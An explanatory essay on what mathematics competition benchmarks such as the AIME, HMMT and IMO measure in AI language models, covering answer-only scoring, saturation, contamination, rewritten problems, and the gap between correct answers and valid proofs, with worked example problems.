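# What Mathematics Competition Benchmarks Measure and What They Leave Out

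## Mathematics competitions as AI benchmarks

Mathematics competitions are timed exams, mostly for school pupils and undergraduates, with problems that call for ingenuity more than advanced knowledge. Since about 2021, AI developers have used sets of these problems, called competition benchmarks, to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer runs a model on the problems and publishes the percentage it solves correctly, which people use to rank the model against other models and sometimes against the best human contestants.

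Competition benchmarks take their question formats from the contests themselves. Most use answer-only questions, where the marker compares only the final number or expression with a reference answer. A few use problems that require a proof, an argument that establishes a statement completely.

### The contests

In the United States, the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs a series of contests that leads to the national team. Students start with the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which have 25 multiple-choice questions and last 75 minutes. Top scorers qualify for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Every AIME answer is an integer from 000 to 999, and students get no credit for their working. Students with the highest combined AMC and AIME scores go on to the United States of America Mathematical Olympiad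 (USAMO), where they write full proofs for six problems over two days, and human graders mark them.

The integer rule affects how AIME questions are worded. In 1990 contestants had to find the probability that ten tosses of a fair coin never produce two heads in a row. A run of tosses with no two heads in a row ends either in tails, after any such run one toss shorter, or in tails and then heads, after any such run two tosses shorter. The number of these runs for each length is therefore the sum of the previous two: 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, up to 144 for ten tosses. There are 1,024 possible runs of ten tosses, so the probability is 144/1024, or 9/64 in lowest terms. Because the answer sheet does not accept fractions, contestants had to give the numerator plus the denominator, entered as 073.

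Students at Harvard and MIT run a separate contest, the HMMT, with editions in February and November. The February edition includes a team round with proofs, but AI evaluators use the individual rounds, which need only short answers. The answers can be fractions, roots or longer expressions as well as integers, and the questions are generally harder than the AIME's.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the level above the national olympiads. Each country sends up to six pre-university students, who have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Graders give each proof up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. Even strong teams miss many of those points. In July 2026, when 117 countries competed in Shanghai, a gold medal required 29 points. The UK came equal eighth, but the marks in the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) show that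 only one of its six members solved problem 3 or problem 6, and that the other five scored at most one point on each.

### How a model gets its score

Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, described the scoring of answer-only questions in useful detail. Their project, which has the same name as the paper, ran new models on new contests as soon as the problems came out. The procedure goes like this:

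1. The evaluator sends the model the text of one problem, with an instruction to put the final answer in a "boxed" command. This is a piece of LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics, that draws a frame round an expression.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and finishes with the box. The MathArena team let each response run to 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one).
3. A program extracts the contents of the box and compares them with the reference answer. For the AIME this means comparing two integers. For the HMMT the program has to know that √8 and 2√2 are the same number, so the team wrote a parser that turns LaTeX into algebraic expressions and checks whether they are equivalent.
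4. The evaluator repeats all this, because the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. The MathArena team took four responses per question and averaged.

The score is final-answer accuracy, the share of answer-only questions that a model answers correctly. The two versions of the AIME each year have 30 questions in total, so running a model four times on both gives 120 attempts. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 91.7% on the 2025 AIME, which means that 110 of its 120 attempts were correct.

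In step 3, a parser that misreads a couple of answers can change the ranking because the test has so few questions. The team therefore had a second language model judge whether each answer matched the reference, and people reviewed every case where the parser and the judge disagreed. By August 2026, the team had stopped using the parser for its newer, harder questions, whose answers were too complicated for it, and relied on a language model alone. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports that this judge agreed with the correct label on 99.65% of past responses.

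This scoring does not involve reading the solution. On the coin problem, a model gets full credit if it lists the first few counts, guesses that the pattern continues and writes 73, but no credit if it justifies the pattern and then makes a mistake reducing 144/1024.

### From school arithmetic to the AIME

Developers settled on the answer-only format largely because it is cheap. Balunović and colleagues spent about $2,000 running 30 models through their contests, and running o4-mini once through one answer-only contest cost $1.97 on average. Proofs take far more work to grade. Contests typically do not publish their grading schemes, so for the 2025 USAMO the team's experts had to write one, and two judges then graded every solution independently.

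An answer key also prevents disputes over whether an answer is correct, even between laboratories that disagree about which model is better. And the contests supply new problems every year, which the organisers have already checked for originality. Writing new questions is expensive by comparison. Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of difficult questions across many subjects, offered a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions.

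The first widely used test sets of this kind were much easier than the AIME. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, has about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems. MATH, from the same year, has 12,500 problems from American high-school contests, including the AMC and the AIME. Its reference solutions put the final answer in a box, which is probably where the convention comes from. The best models of 2021 solved fewer than 10% of the MATH problems.

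But by 2025 both sets were largely saturated, meaning that the best systems scored so near the maximum that the tests no longer separated them. Evaluators had moved on to the AIME by then, and the 2024 AIME was already close to saturation. Balunović and colleagues also found strong signs that it was contaminated, meaning that its questions or their solutions were in the models' training data, so they turned to contests that were only weeks old.

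Models soon scored well on new problems too. On four answer-only contests from early 2025, totaling 143 problems, the three best models averaged between 86% and 88%. On the February HMMT, o4-mini scored 82.5%, while the top 1% of human participants scored 66.8%.

### Where scores stood in late 2026

The AIME now does little to distinguish the strongest AI models. The evaluation company LayerLens classed the test as saturated in *Claude Opus 4.7 on AIME 2026*, where that Anthropic model scored 90.0% and ranked only sixth of 13. One vendor's leaderboard would be weak evidence by itself, but Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so the result is more likely to understate than overstate how saturated the test is.

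Dekoninck and colleagues have retired all of MathArena's competition benchmarks from active use, citing saturation and contamination. The team had added some of these benchmarks because they were hard. These included Apex, a selection of the most difficult final-answer problems from 2025 contests, and two undergraduate proof contests, the Putnam in North America and the Miklós Schweitzer in Hungary, whose official juries had agreed to mark the models' work. The team also retired the 2026 USAMO, although no model had reached 25% on the USAMO a year earlier. MathArena's active tests now use material from recent research papers.

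The IMO followed in July 2026, and within days several companies reported full marks. In 2024, Google's systems had solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, and had taken two to three days. The next year, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42, which the IMO's president confirmed. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI also scored 35 that year.

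An IMO solution has no answer key, so it matters a good deal who marks the proofs. The most fully documented case is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the technical report published with the model. Opus 5 worked without tools and wrote four solutions to each of the six problems. A language model drafted a marking rubric for each problem, and Anthropic's staff checked the rubrics against publicly available solutions. Three models then judged every solution, which counted as correct only if all three accepted it, and they accepted all 24. Human experts also marked one solution per problem, which Anthropic had chosen in advance by its position in the packet, and gave each 7 out of 7.

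The company did the grading itself, and two of the three judging models were its own products, so the human marks are the main evidence. Contamination is a minor concern because the model's knowledge cutoff was May 2026, before contestants sat the papers on July 15 and 16.

According to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, said that the IMO's organisers had awarded an official score of 42 points to its model dots-note-3.0. The company said it had submitted the model's solutions to them within a time limit and without human intervention. The version of the model that the public can download did not earn this score. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) notes that the company used a separate branch of the model inside custom software that generated proofs recursively and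 used tools to evaluate and improve them.

The remaining reports are less detailed. Huawei announced full marks for its system Celia. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math, and reported 42 points for each. AFP names no grader for either announcement. Some of these scores might drop a point or two under strict marking, but the systems would have to lose many more points to fall well below the best of the 666 human contestants, seven of whom got full marks.

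### What a score is evidence for

A developer can now truthfully say that its model answers nearly every AIME question correctly, but whether the model is good at mathematics is a separate question. Specialists in educational testing call the ability a test is meant to measure the construct, which here is mathematical ability. They use validity to mean the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a test score. No test is valid or invalid in itself, because the same score can be excellent evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

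Suppose a country held its driving test only in a car park, where candidates reverse into a bay, steer round some cones and stop on a line. The examiner marks carefully, and a candidate who comes back the next day gets the same mark. The mark has high validity as a measure of whether someone can control a car at low speed, but employers and insurers will take it to mean that the person can drive. The evidence for that is weak, because nobody has seen the candidate join a motorway or deal with a cyclist. This fault is called construct underrepresentation, which means that the test fails to sample important parts of the ability it is supposed to measure.

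A benchmark's scores do not show which skills it leaves out, and making the problems harder does not fix the omission. Harder problems can separate good performers from excellent ones on the skill being tested, but they do not measure the other skills. The progression from GSM8K to MATH to the AIME and HMMT mostly followed this pattern. The problems became far more difficult, but grading still considered only the final answer.

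The IMO tests a wider range of abilities than answer-only competitions because its graders read whole arguments, and a model can do well on answers and badly on proofs. It still leaves a lot out. Dekoninck and colleagues concede that even their newer research-level tests focus on problem solving and don't measure other abilities, including conjecturing and communicating ideas accurately.

Somebody has to invent the six olympiad problems each year, but olympiad scores don't measure that skill, and a contestant can score 42 out of 42 without ever having invented a problem. In *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, Bradford (2026), a New York high-school student who competes in olympiads, thinks the best AI is probably better than any individual at solving olympiad problems. But Bradford calls this "a narrow piece of olympiad math" and has found that AI's skill at solving problems carries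 over poorly to writing good ones. This is one student's experience, and newer models may do better.

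## What problems with numerical answers test and which problems they exclude

The person who invents a contest problem does part of the mathematics before any contestant reads it. They pick a question worth asking, make sure it has an answer, and check that a school pupil could find it in the time allowed. Contestants, and AI models given the same tests, only have to solve the problem.

### One problem worked in full

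How many subsets of {1, 2, ..., 10} contain no two consecutive integers? The subset {2, 5, 9} counts, but {2, 3, 9} does not. The empty set also counts, since it contains no integers.

A solver might begin by treating a subset as a row of ten marks, one for each number, reading "in" or "out". The condition is then that no two "in" marks are adjacent. A solver who remembers the coin question from the 1990 AIME can stop here, because the two questions are the same with heads for "in" and tails for "out". The answer is 144, the numerator of 144/1024.

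A solver who does not remember it can divide the subsets into two cases, much as with the coin tosses. Let a(n) be the number of suitable subsets of {1, 2, ..., n}. There are a(n−1) that leave out n, and a(n−2) that include it, because those must also leave out n−1. So

a(n) = a(n−1) + a(n−2).

This is a recurrence, a rule that produces each term of a sequence from earlier terms, and it needs two starting values. For n = 1 the suitable subsets are the empty set and {1}, so a(1) = 2. For n = 2 they are the empty set, {1} and {2}, so a(2) = 3. Eight accurate additions then give a(10) = 144.

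Solving this small problem involves restating it, splitting it into cases, setting up a recurrence and calculating carefully. A mistake in any of these steps can lead to a wrong answer. For example, a solver who forgets the empty set starts from 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 3, and gets 89.

A solver can also check the result by counting the subsets of each size. To choose k numbers with no two adjacent, the solver puts the 10−k "out" marks in a row, which leaves 11−k places that can each hold one "in" mark (between them or at the ends), and picks k of those places. For k from 0 to 5 this gives 1, 10, 36, 56, 35 and 6 subsets, which add up to 144. Checking an answer by a second method is a good mathematical habit, but it earns no extra credit under the answer key.

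### What the setter guarantees

The question about subsets comes with unstated guarantees. It has a short, elementary solution and exactly one right answer, and the statement contains all the information the solver needs. Each guarantee saves the contestant a kind of work, and researchers usually lack these guarantees.

Competition problems have solutions, so contestants never have to find out whether the question is a sensible one. When an olympiad problem begins with "prove that", the statement is true, and nobody needs to look for a counterexample. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, warned contestants at the 2001 IMO that in research "you don't know for sure what you are trying to prove". *What advice would you give to young people starting out in math* quotes the speech at length. SciLogs, a German science-blogging site, reported a later talk in which Wiles said that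 "if you know something is true, it's much easier to prove it". In theory, not knowing should waste about half one's time, but in practice people can spend years on a proof before they look for a counterexample and quickly find one.

Knowing that a short solution exists also helps contestants. The AIME allows 12 minutes per question and the IMO 90 minutes per problem, so a contestant whose algebra has run to four pages knows there is a better method and goes back to look for it. The contestant also knows that the solution needs only tools a school pupil could have. *Riemann-Bench* (2026), a test built from problems that mathematicians met in their own research, contrasts its problems, which can take weeks, with IMO problems, which people can solve in a few hours with known tools.

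Researchers spend much of their time on work that this guarantee makes unnecessary. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, lists some of it in *On requests for career advice*: reading the literature, applying known techniques, trying model problems and special cases, and looking for counterexamples. Researchers also have to decide whether to continue with a problem after six months of work.

The third guarantee is that the problem supplies all the data needed to solve it. A contestant does not have to look anything up, choose what to assume or work out which facts about a real situation matter, as people do in mathematical modelling. Contest problems also seldom include much irrelevant information. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, a Google DeepMind team, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), took advantage of this when altering old contest problems to make them harder to recognise.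 They added a set of 50 random integers and the function f(x) = x² + 2x + 1 to a question about families of sets, though neither is relevant to the answer. A model has to ignore these additions, but the altered problem still contains all the data it needs.

Knowing that a problem has a single answer can reveal a theorem to the solver. Suppose a question asks for the sum of the distances from a point in an equilateral triangle of height 6 to the three sides, without saying where the point is. If there is one right answer, the position cannot matter, so the solver can move the point to a corner, where two of the distances are zero and the third is the height, which gives 6. Someone who came across this sum outside a question would have to discover the theorem that it is the same for every point.

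All of this can separate a contest problem from a research problem even when both concern the same mathematics. Gowers (2011) argued in *How do IMO Problems Compare with Research Problems?* that the absence of university-level concepts from the IMO is only part of the difference. Gowers illustrated the rest with Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure, because it has supplied both kinds of problem.

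In a problem from the 1964 IMO, for example, seventeen people all write to each other, each pair about only one of three topics. Contestants had to prove that some three people all write to each other about the same topic. Any one person has 16 correspondents, so that person discusses some topic with at least six of them. If two of those six also discuss it with each other, those two and the first person form the trio. If not, the six use only two topics among themselves, and repeating the argument finishes the proof.

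The more general research question is how many people it takes to force such a trio when there are k topics, and how fast that number grows as k increases. Here the researcher isn't given a number such as 17. Whether the number grows faster than every exponential function was a major open problem until OpenAI announced a proof that it does, along with solutions to nine other major problems. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers says he had not necessarily expected to live to see this one solved.

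### Which subjects appear

The IMO draws its problems from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Mathematical Reviews and zbMATH's *MSC2020* (2020), the scheme journals use to sort research papers, divides mathematics as a whole into 63 top-level classes. The table below matches the four olympiad areas, with typical topics, to the closest classes.

| IMO area | Typical topics | Nearest top-level classes |
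|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Inequalities, polynomials, functional equations, sequences | Field theory and polynomials; real functions; difference and functional equations; sequences and series |
| Combinatorics | Counting, graphs, tilings, games | Combinatorics; convex and discrete geometry; game theory |
| Geometry | Triangles, circles, angles, lengths | Geometry |
| Number theory | Primes, divisibility, equations in integers | Number theory |

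On a generous reading, then, nine of the 63 classes have an olympiad counterpart. Those without one include algebraic geometry, category theory, measure and integration, functions of a complex variable and, further down the list, fluid mechanics, quantum theory and biology.

The count partly exaggerates the gap, because the 63 classes include the history of mathematics and mathematics education. It also understates the gap, because the olympiad covers only the elementary part of the classes it touches. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem belongs to number theory and a schoolchild can understand its statement, but Wiles's proof relies on elliptic curves and modular forms, which no IMO contestant needs.

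This choice of subjects makes sense for the IMO because contestants from different countries share roughly school mathematics plus whatever their coaches have taught them. A language model isn't limited in this way, since its training data also include university textbooks. Its olympiad score is not evidence of how well it does quantum theory, measure theory, or anything else the contest leaves out.

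### When there is no number to check

An answer-only benchmark also needs a result to compare with its answer key, and many common kinds of mathematical statement do not have one. A question writer can always make up a related question that does.

| Kind of statement | Example | Related question with a number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | For every n there are n consecutive whole numbers that are all composite | Where does the first run of five start? | 24 |
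| Infinitude | There are infinitely many primes of the form 4k+3 | What do the first five add up to? | 63 |
| Equivalence | An odd prime is a sum of two squares exactly when it has the form 4k+1 | How many odd primes below 100 are sums of two squares? | 11 |
| Structure | Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way | How many divisors does 100 have? | 9 |

Primes of the form 4k+3 are those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. To prove that there are infinitely many, suppose that a finite list contains them all, and let N be 4 times the product of the list, minus 1. Then N leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. It is odd, so all its prime factors are odd, and they cannot all have the form 4k+1, because a product of such numbers also has that form. So N has a prime factor p of the form 4k+3. If p were on the list, it would divide both N and N+1, and would therefore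 divide 1, which is impossible. So p is not on the list, which contradicts the assumption that the list was complete.

To answer the numerical version, the solver writes 3 + 7 + 11 + 19 + 23 = 63. This needs a short list of primes and some addition. A solver who believed that only five such primes exist would also get full marks.

The numerical problems in the other rows leave out their theorems in much the same way. A solver can find the answer 24 by looking for a gap in a list of primes, and the answer 11 by testing the 24 odd primes below 100 one at a time. The divisors of 100 are easy to list by hand, and the usual shortcut for counting them relies on unique factorisation, but a solver can use it without knowing that unique factorisation needs a proof.

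Existence statements are also hard to test with numerical answers. If the question is whether something exists, a random guess of yes or no is right half the time. If the question asks for an example, there may be thousands of correct ones, so a single reference answer isn't enough for grading, although a program can sometimes check whether a proposed example works.

### Finding and rewriting problems

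Benchmark builders can therefore either search for contest problems that already end in a number or rewrite those that do not. Khatibi, Radamovich and Brenner (2025), in *EEFSUVA*, searched regional and national olympiads in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union because they wanted problems that models were less likely to have practised on. They kept only questions with numerical answers. A typical contest gave them at most two usable problems, and often no more than one. They ended up with 39 problems, most of them from these olympiads, and also used six from the writings of the Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold. The set has no geometry problems.

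They gave two reasons for leaving out proofs. One was that a person can check a number in seconds and without dispute. The other was that models recognise many proof questions as standard and can reproduce the usual proof. The second reason is doubtful, because Luong and colleagues found in the same year that most models did much worse on proofs than on answers.

OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking solved 36% of the *EEFSUVA* problems and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none, even though a problem counted as failed only after two wrong attempts. Problems with numerical answers can therefore be hard. The MathArena project gave GPT-5 38% on the 2025 IMO, but that figure is a share of the points for written proofs. The two percentages measure different things, though Khatibi and colleagues took their closeness as a sign of comparable difficulty.

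Grading only the final answer can leave most of a problem untested, even when nobody has rewritten the problem. One such problem asks for the greatest integer n above 10 that leaves an odd remainder when divided by every square between 2 and n/2. The answer is 505. A full solution has to show that 505 works, which takes 14 divisions, and that no larger number does, which takes a clever argument about the odd squares between n/4 and n/3. A script that tests every number up to 10,000 also finds 505 and nothing larger. This search doesn't rule out a larger example beyond 10,000, but it earns the same mark as a full solution.

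Rewriting produces far more problems with numerical answers. For *RIMO*, Chen, Qin and Shu (2025) rewrote 335 problems from IMO material dated 1959 to 2023 so that each has a single integer answer. Of these, 236 came from shortlists, from which the IMO jury picks its six problems, and 99 from the contest papers. Another 456 remain proof problems in a separate part of the benchmark. The researchers say that the rewritten problems keep the logical core and difficulty of the originals.

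Their own examples make this hard to accept. A proof that several circles pass through one point may become "how many common points do the circumcircles have", and any experienced contestant will guess one. Another example starts from an n × n table in which the entry in row i and column j is ij/(n+1), rounded down. The original problem is to find every n for which the entries add up to n²(n−1)/4. These are the n for which n+1 is prime, and the proof pairs off the entries in each column. The revised problem is to find the smallest such n that is not itself prime, and the answer key gives 4. A solver can find 4 by filling in a few small tables, without noticing that the sum has anything to do with primes.

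The answer key is also wrong. For n = 1 the table has a single entry, 1/2 rounded down, which is 0, and n²(n−1)/4 is also 0. Since 1 is not a prime, the correct answer is 1, and a model that reasons correctly is marked wrong. One faulty problem does not discredit the other 334, and the best of the ten models that Chen, Qin and Shu tested scored only 63%, so many of the remade problems must have been difficult for the models of the time. But the error does show that a rewritten problem is a new problem, so the official solution no longer guarantees that its answer key is right.

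Luong and colleagues built IMO-AnswerBench more carefully. It has 400 problems from national, regional and international olympiads, 100 in each of the IMO's four areas. They chose problems with short answers where they could and reformulated others, trying to make sure that a lucky guess would not be enough. One original problem asks for all integers m ≥ 2 with a certain property, and the answer is all odd numbers and all powers of 2. The new version asks how many such m there are up to 2,000. That range contains 999 odd numbers and 10 powers of 2, so the answer is 1,009. A solver who misses the powers of 2 will answer 999 and get no credit.

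Few conversions to a numerical answer work better than this one. The number depends on the whole classification, so a solver almost certainly has to find the classification to get it. But the solver can now earn the mark without proving that the classification is right.

The team also changed yes-or-no questions to require a number. In one original problem, the solver must decide whether, for some positive integer n, infinitely many integer triples (a, b, c) make a certain fraction equal to n. The answer is yes, which anyone could guess. In the replacement, the fraction is slightly different and the solver must find the smallest n that works, which is 3. The solver can still give this answer without proving that 1 and 2 fail.

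Luong and colleagues had the most trouble with geometry, because most olympiad geometry problems ask for a proof. They acknowledge that their geometry set leans towards angles and side lengths for this reason. For example, one problem from a US team selection test asks contestants to prove that an angle is 45°, but the benchmark asks for a third of that angle instead. A solver can place the triangle in coordinates, compute the angle numerically and answer 15 without explaining why the angle is 45°. Only 11 of the 100 geometry problems are at the level of the hardest IMO problems, compared with 47 in number theory. The format can't be the whole explanation, since algebra also has 11.

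Using harder mathematics does not remove this limitation. The 25 problems in *Riemann-Bench* are not guaranteed to have quick, elementary solutions, but each still has a unique closed-form answer.

### Patience and ideas

A numerical answer can come from a long calculation or a good idea, and an answer-only score does not show which. The research group Epoch AI examined this difference in 2025 in a study of Grok 4, then xAI's new model. xAI paid for the study, but Epoch AI controlled what it published. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* is now mostly of historical interest as an account of what AI can do, but its examples are still a good guide to what the problems demand.

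In one problem from the 2025 AIME, the parabola y = x² − 4 is rotated by 60° counterclockwise about the origin, and the task is to find where the original and rotated curves meet in the fourth quadrant. Grok 4 and competing models applied the rotation formula, substituted one equation into the other and solved the resulting equation of degree four. But the parabola is symmetric about the y-axis, so rotating it by 60° has the same effect as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x. The reflection leaves every point on this line in place, so any point where the parabola meets the line is on both curves. The solver therefore only needs the quadratic x² − 4 = −√3x.

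Epoch AI called the first approach "grinding out" a solution. Grok 4 was the best model yet at this, averaging 88% on the AIME, the HMMT and a practice version of the AIME. All but four of the 105 problems in those sets had been solved by at least one model. According to the analysis, cleverness in contests at this level mainly saves time. Saving time is much more valuable to a pupil with 12 minutes per question than to a model that can do pages of algebra without mistakes.

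How far brute force can go on a problem also depends on the tools allowed. Another 2025 AIME question asks how many ordered triples of positive integers up to 3⁶ have cubes that add up to a multiple of 3⁷. No model had solved it in the published runs without tools, but a short Python program makes it easy. A program can also solve the subsets problem by checking all 1,024 subsets. An AIME score obtained with a code interpreter therefore measures something different from one obtained without it.

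For contrast, Epoch AI picked a 2024 IMO problem that neither calculation nor background knowledge seems to help solve. Turbo the snail has to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns, from the top row to the bottom. Every row except the first and last hides exactly one monster, and no column has more than one. When Turbo meets a monster, he goes back to the top, remembering where the monster was. How many attempts does he need to be certain of getting across?

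Trying the columns one by one could take 2,023 attempts. The answer is three. On the first attempt Turbo walks along the second row until he finds its monster. That column has no other monster, so if he can reach the cell directly below this one, he can walk straight down to the bottom. He can get there by going round on the left or on the right. Both detours pass through the third row, which has only one monster, so at most one of them fails. (If the first monster is at the edge of the board, Turbo needs a different route, a staircase, but three attempts are still enough.)

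Two attempts are not enough. The first cell Turbo enters in the second row may hold a monster. On his second attempt, the first cell he enters in the third row cannot be directly below that monster, so it may also hold a monster.

Grok 4 failed in all ten attempts at this problem, although several gave the answer 3 with an invalid strategy. Epoch AI concluded that the harder olympiad problems need abstraction, creativity and depth, which the models of 2025 mostly lacked. Models have improved a great deal since then, as their full marks at the 2026 IMO show. But the parabola and snail problems still require different skills, and a benchmark would count a correct answer to either one equally.

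People who know olympiads well tend to stress that the problems require invention. Evan Chen, an olympiad coach, tells newcomers that knowing the relevant theorems is not enough, because in competitions "you often invent recipes on the fly". *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) says that the IMO's selection process filters out candidate problems too similar to known ones, and infers that solving the remaining problems takes original insight.

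The inference is a bit quick, since a new problem can still be solved with an old technique. *What advice would you give to young people starting out in math* quotes the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, who argued that the only test of originality in mathematics is original work, and that an exam that tries to test it turns into a game of "stunts and tricks".

The evidence on whether AI models answer these problems from memory is mixed. Khatibi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a game with boxes and coins, and in its written reasoning it used a formula that it attributed to the IMO shortlist. They think it had mistaken the problem for a similar one and borrowed the answer. But when Luong and colleagues tested five models on their 400 problems, scores were only 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points lower on altered versions than on the originals. If the models had mainly been remembering answers,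 their scores should have fallen further.

Bradford, the student competitor, rejects the argument that contest problems are too artificial to count because their setters design them around techniques a keen high-schooler knows. Bradford once made up a problem and took about forty minutes to solve it. GPT-6 took about three minutes and found a much cleaner solution by a different approach. This is a single anecdote, but the model could not have seen that exact problem before.

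Tao's advice is consistent with both views. In *On requests for career advice*, he calls competitions "a lot of fun" but "very different activities" from learning mathematics or doing research, and tells students not to expect the "cut-and-dried, neat flavour" of an olympiad problem in graduate study. Olympiad training may let someone finish individual steps of a research problem quickly, but most of the solution is slower work, and Tao expects the more "boring" parts of a mathematical education to be more useful in the end.

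Evan Chen (2016), in *against the research vs olympiads mantra*, agrees that research and olympiads differ but wishes people would stop saying so. Chen argues that nobody tells a table tennis champion that table tennis isn't tennis, and that contest winners don't deserve the equivalent remark. Chen blames the word "math", which can mean training for contests, learning university subjects or working on open problems. This is a fair defence of the students, who mostly claim to be good at contests, but a weaker defence of a company that publishes an AIME score under the heading "math", because readers will read the word more broadly.

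## Correct answers without valid proofs

Mathematicians accept a result once somebody has proved it, but an answer-only question gives a lucky guess the same full credit as a proof. In 2025 several research teams examined the arguments behind AI models' answers and found most of the arguments invalid. The best models now write far better proofs, but the exact improvement is hard to measure because proofs are much harder to mark than numerical answers.

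### How a guess earns full marks

When every pair of points on the edge of a disc is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same spot inside, the lines divide the disc into regions. One, two, three, four and five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Six points give 31, so doubling is the wrong rule even though it fits the first five counts.

To find the real rule, draw the lines one at a time. Each new line adds one region, plus one more for every earlier line that it crosses inside the disc. The disc starts as a single region, so the total is 1 plus the number of lines plus the number of crossings. With n points there are C(n,2) lines, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(n,4) crossings, because any four points form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross exactly once. So the number of regions is

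C(n,4) + C(n,2) + 1.

For ten points this is 210 + 45 + 1 = 256, whereas doubling gives 512.

A setter who asks about five points therefore rewards the false doubling rule. Asking about ten points instead prevents this, but it doesn't rule out other guesses. Suppose a solver counts the regions for one to seven points and gets 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31 and 57. The solver then writes down the differences between neighbours, the differences between those, and so on, until the fourth row of differences is 1, 1, 1. If that row continues with 1s, working back up the table gives 99, 163 and 256 for eight, nine and ten points. The answer for ten points is correct, but the solver has little more reason to trust this pattern than the doubling rule, which also fitted the first few counts.

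Solvers can make a different kind of guess on problems that require a largest or smallest value. One example is to find the most whole numbers you can pick from 1 to 100 so that none of them divides another. A full solution needs a construction and a bound. The construction is the 50 numbers from 51 to 100, which work because doubling even the smallest of them goes past 100. The bound shows that no larger set works. Every whole number from 1 to 100 is an odd number times a power of 2, and there are only 50 odd numbers in that range. Among any 51 of the numbers, two must therefore share the same odd part, so the smaller divides the larger.

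Someone who finds the construction and only suspects that it is the best possible will answer 50 and get full credit after doing only the easier half of the problem. A guess can still be wrong, since the 25 primes below 100 also satisfy the condition and would suggest an answer of 25. On the Turbo the snail problem, some of Grok 4's attempts reached the right answer without completing even the easier half, which is to find a valid strategy.

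### What the graders found in 2025

In *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), seven evaluators marked five models' solutions to problems drawn from the 455 on the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023. Each evaluator was a former national olympiad medallist or had completed or was working on a relevant PhD. DeepSeek's R1 did best, with 3.8% of its solutions fully correct. OpenAI's o1 had 1.9%, and two models produced no correct solutions.

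On problems with a final answer, R1 answered correctly 63.2% of the time, but none of its correct answers came with a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini answered correctly 48.3% of the time, and 14.3% of its correct answers came with a correct solution. These percentages probably come from small counts (14.3% is one in seven, and o1's 12.5% is one in eight), so the exact values mean little.

Mahdavi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a functional equation. The task is to find every function f on the real numbers such that f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y) for all x and y. A model tries f(x) = kx, sees that it works and stops. That is the right answer, but the solution still has to rule out every other function, which takes a few lines:

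1. Setting y = 0 gives f(x²) = x f(x), so the equation becomes f(x² − y²) = f(x²) − f(y²). It follows that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for all a and b.
2. By the first fact, f((x + 1)²) equals (x + 1)f(x + 1), which is x f(x) + x f(1) + f(x) + f(1).
3. Expanding the square first gives f(x²) + 2f(x) + f(1), which is x f(x) + 2f(x) + f(1).
4. Comparing the two leaves f(x) = x f(1), so k is f(1) and there are no other solutions.

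Old shortlist problems may have been in the models' training data, which makes the low scores more striking. In *Proof or Bluff*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) avoided this issue for most of their models by starting the tests within hours of the 2025 USAMO problems' release. They tested eleven models four times on each of the six problems. Their four judges had been on national IMO teams or had reached the final stage of selection for one.

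The highest score was 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%, by a version of R1 that DeepSeek released two months after the contest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3, OpenAI's o3 got 9.1 and its o4-mini got 8.0. None of the other seven models averaged more than 2 points, and only one of their 168 solutions, by Grok 3, earned full marks.

MathArena gave o4-mini 91.7% on the 2025 AIME, which grades only final answers, but the model scored 19% on the USAMO, which requires proofs. The proof requirement may not explain the whole gap, because the USAMO problems are also harder.

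*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models' correct answers came with valid proofs. Models wrote full solutions to 112 MathArena problems normally scored only on the final answer, and human graders checked the proofs in the solutions that reached the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar answer scores. When a right answer also needed a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by only about 8 points, but o3's fell by almost 30, to 59.5%. So by the middle of 2025, a right answer from one of these models usually came with a valid proof, at least on contest problems of this difficulty, but how often varied by model in a way that could not be predicted from the answer scores.

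The whole corpus has 5,062 proofs by six models on 1,010 problems, and the 13 judges marked 43% of the proofs as correct. That is much higher than the 3.8% from a few months earlier, partly because the models were newer and partly because many of the problems were easier. On IMO shortlist problems, o4-mini's success rate was still just under 20%.

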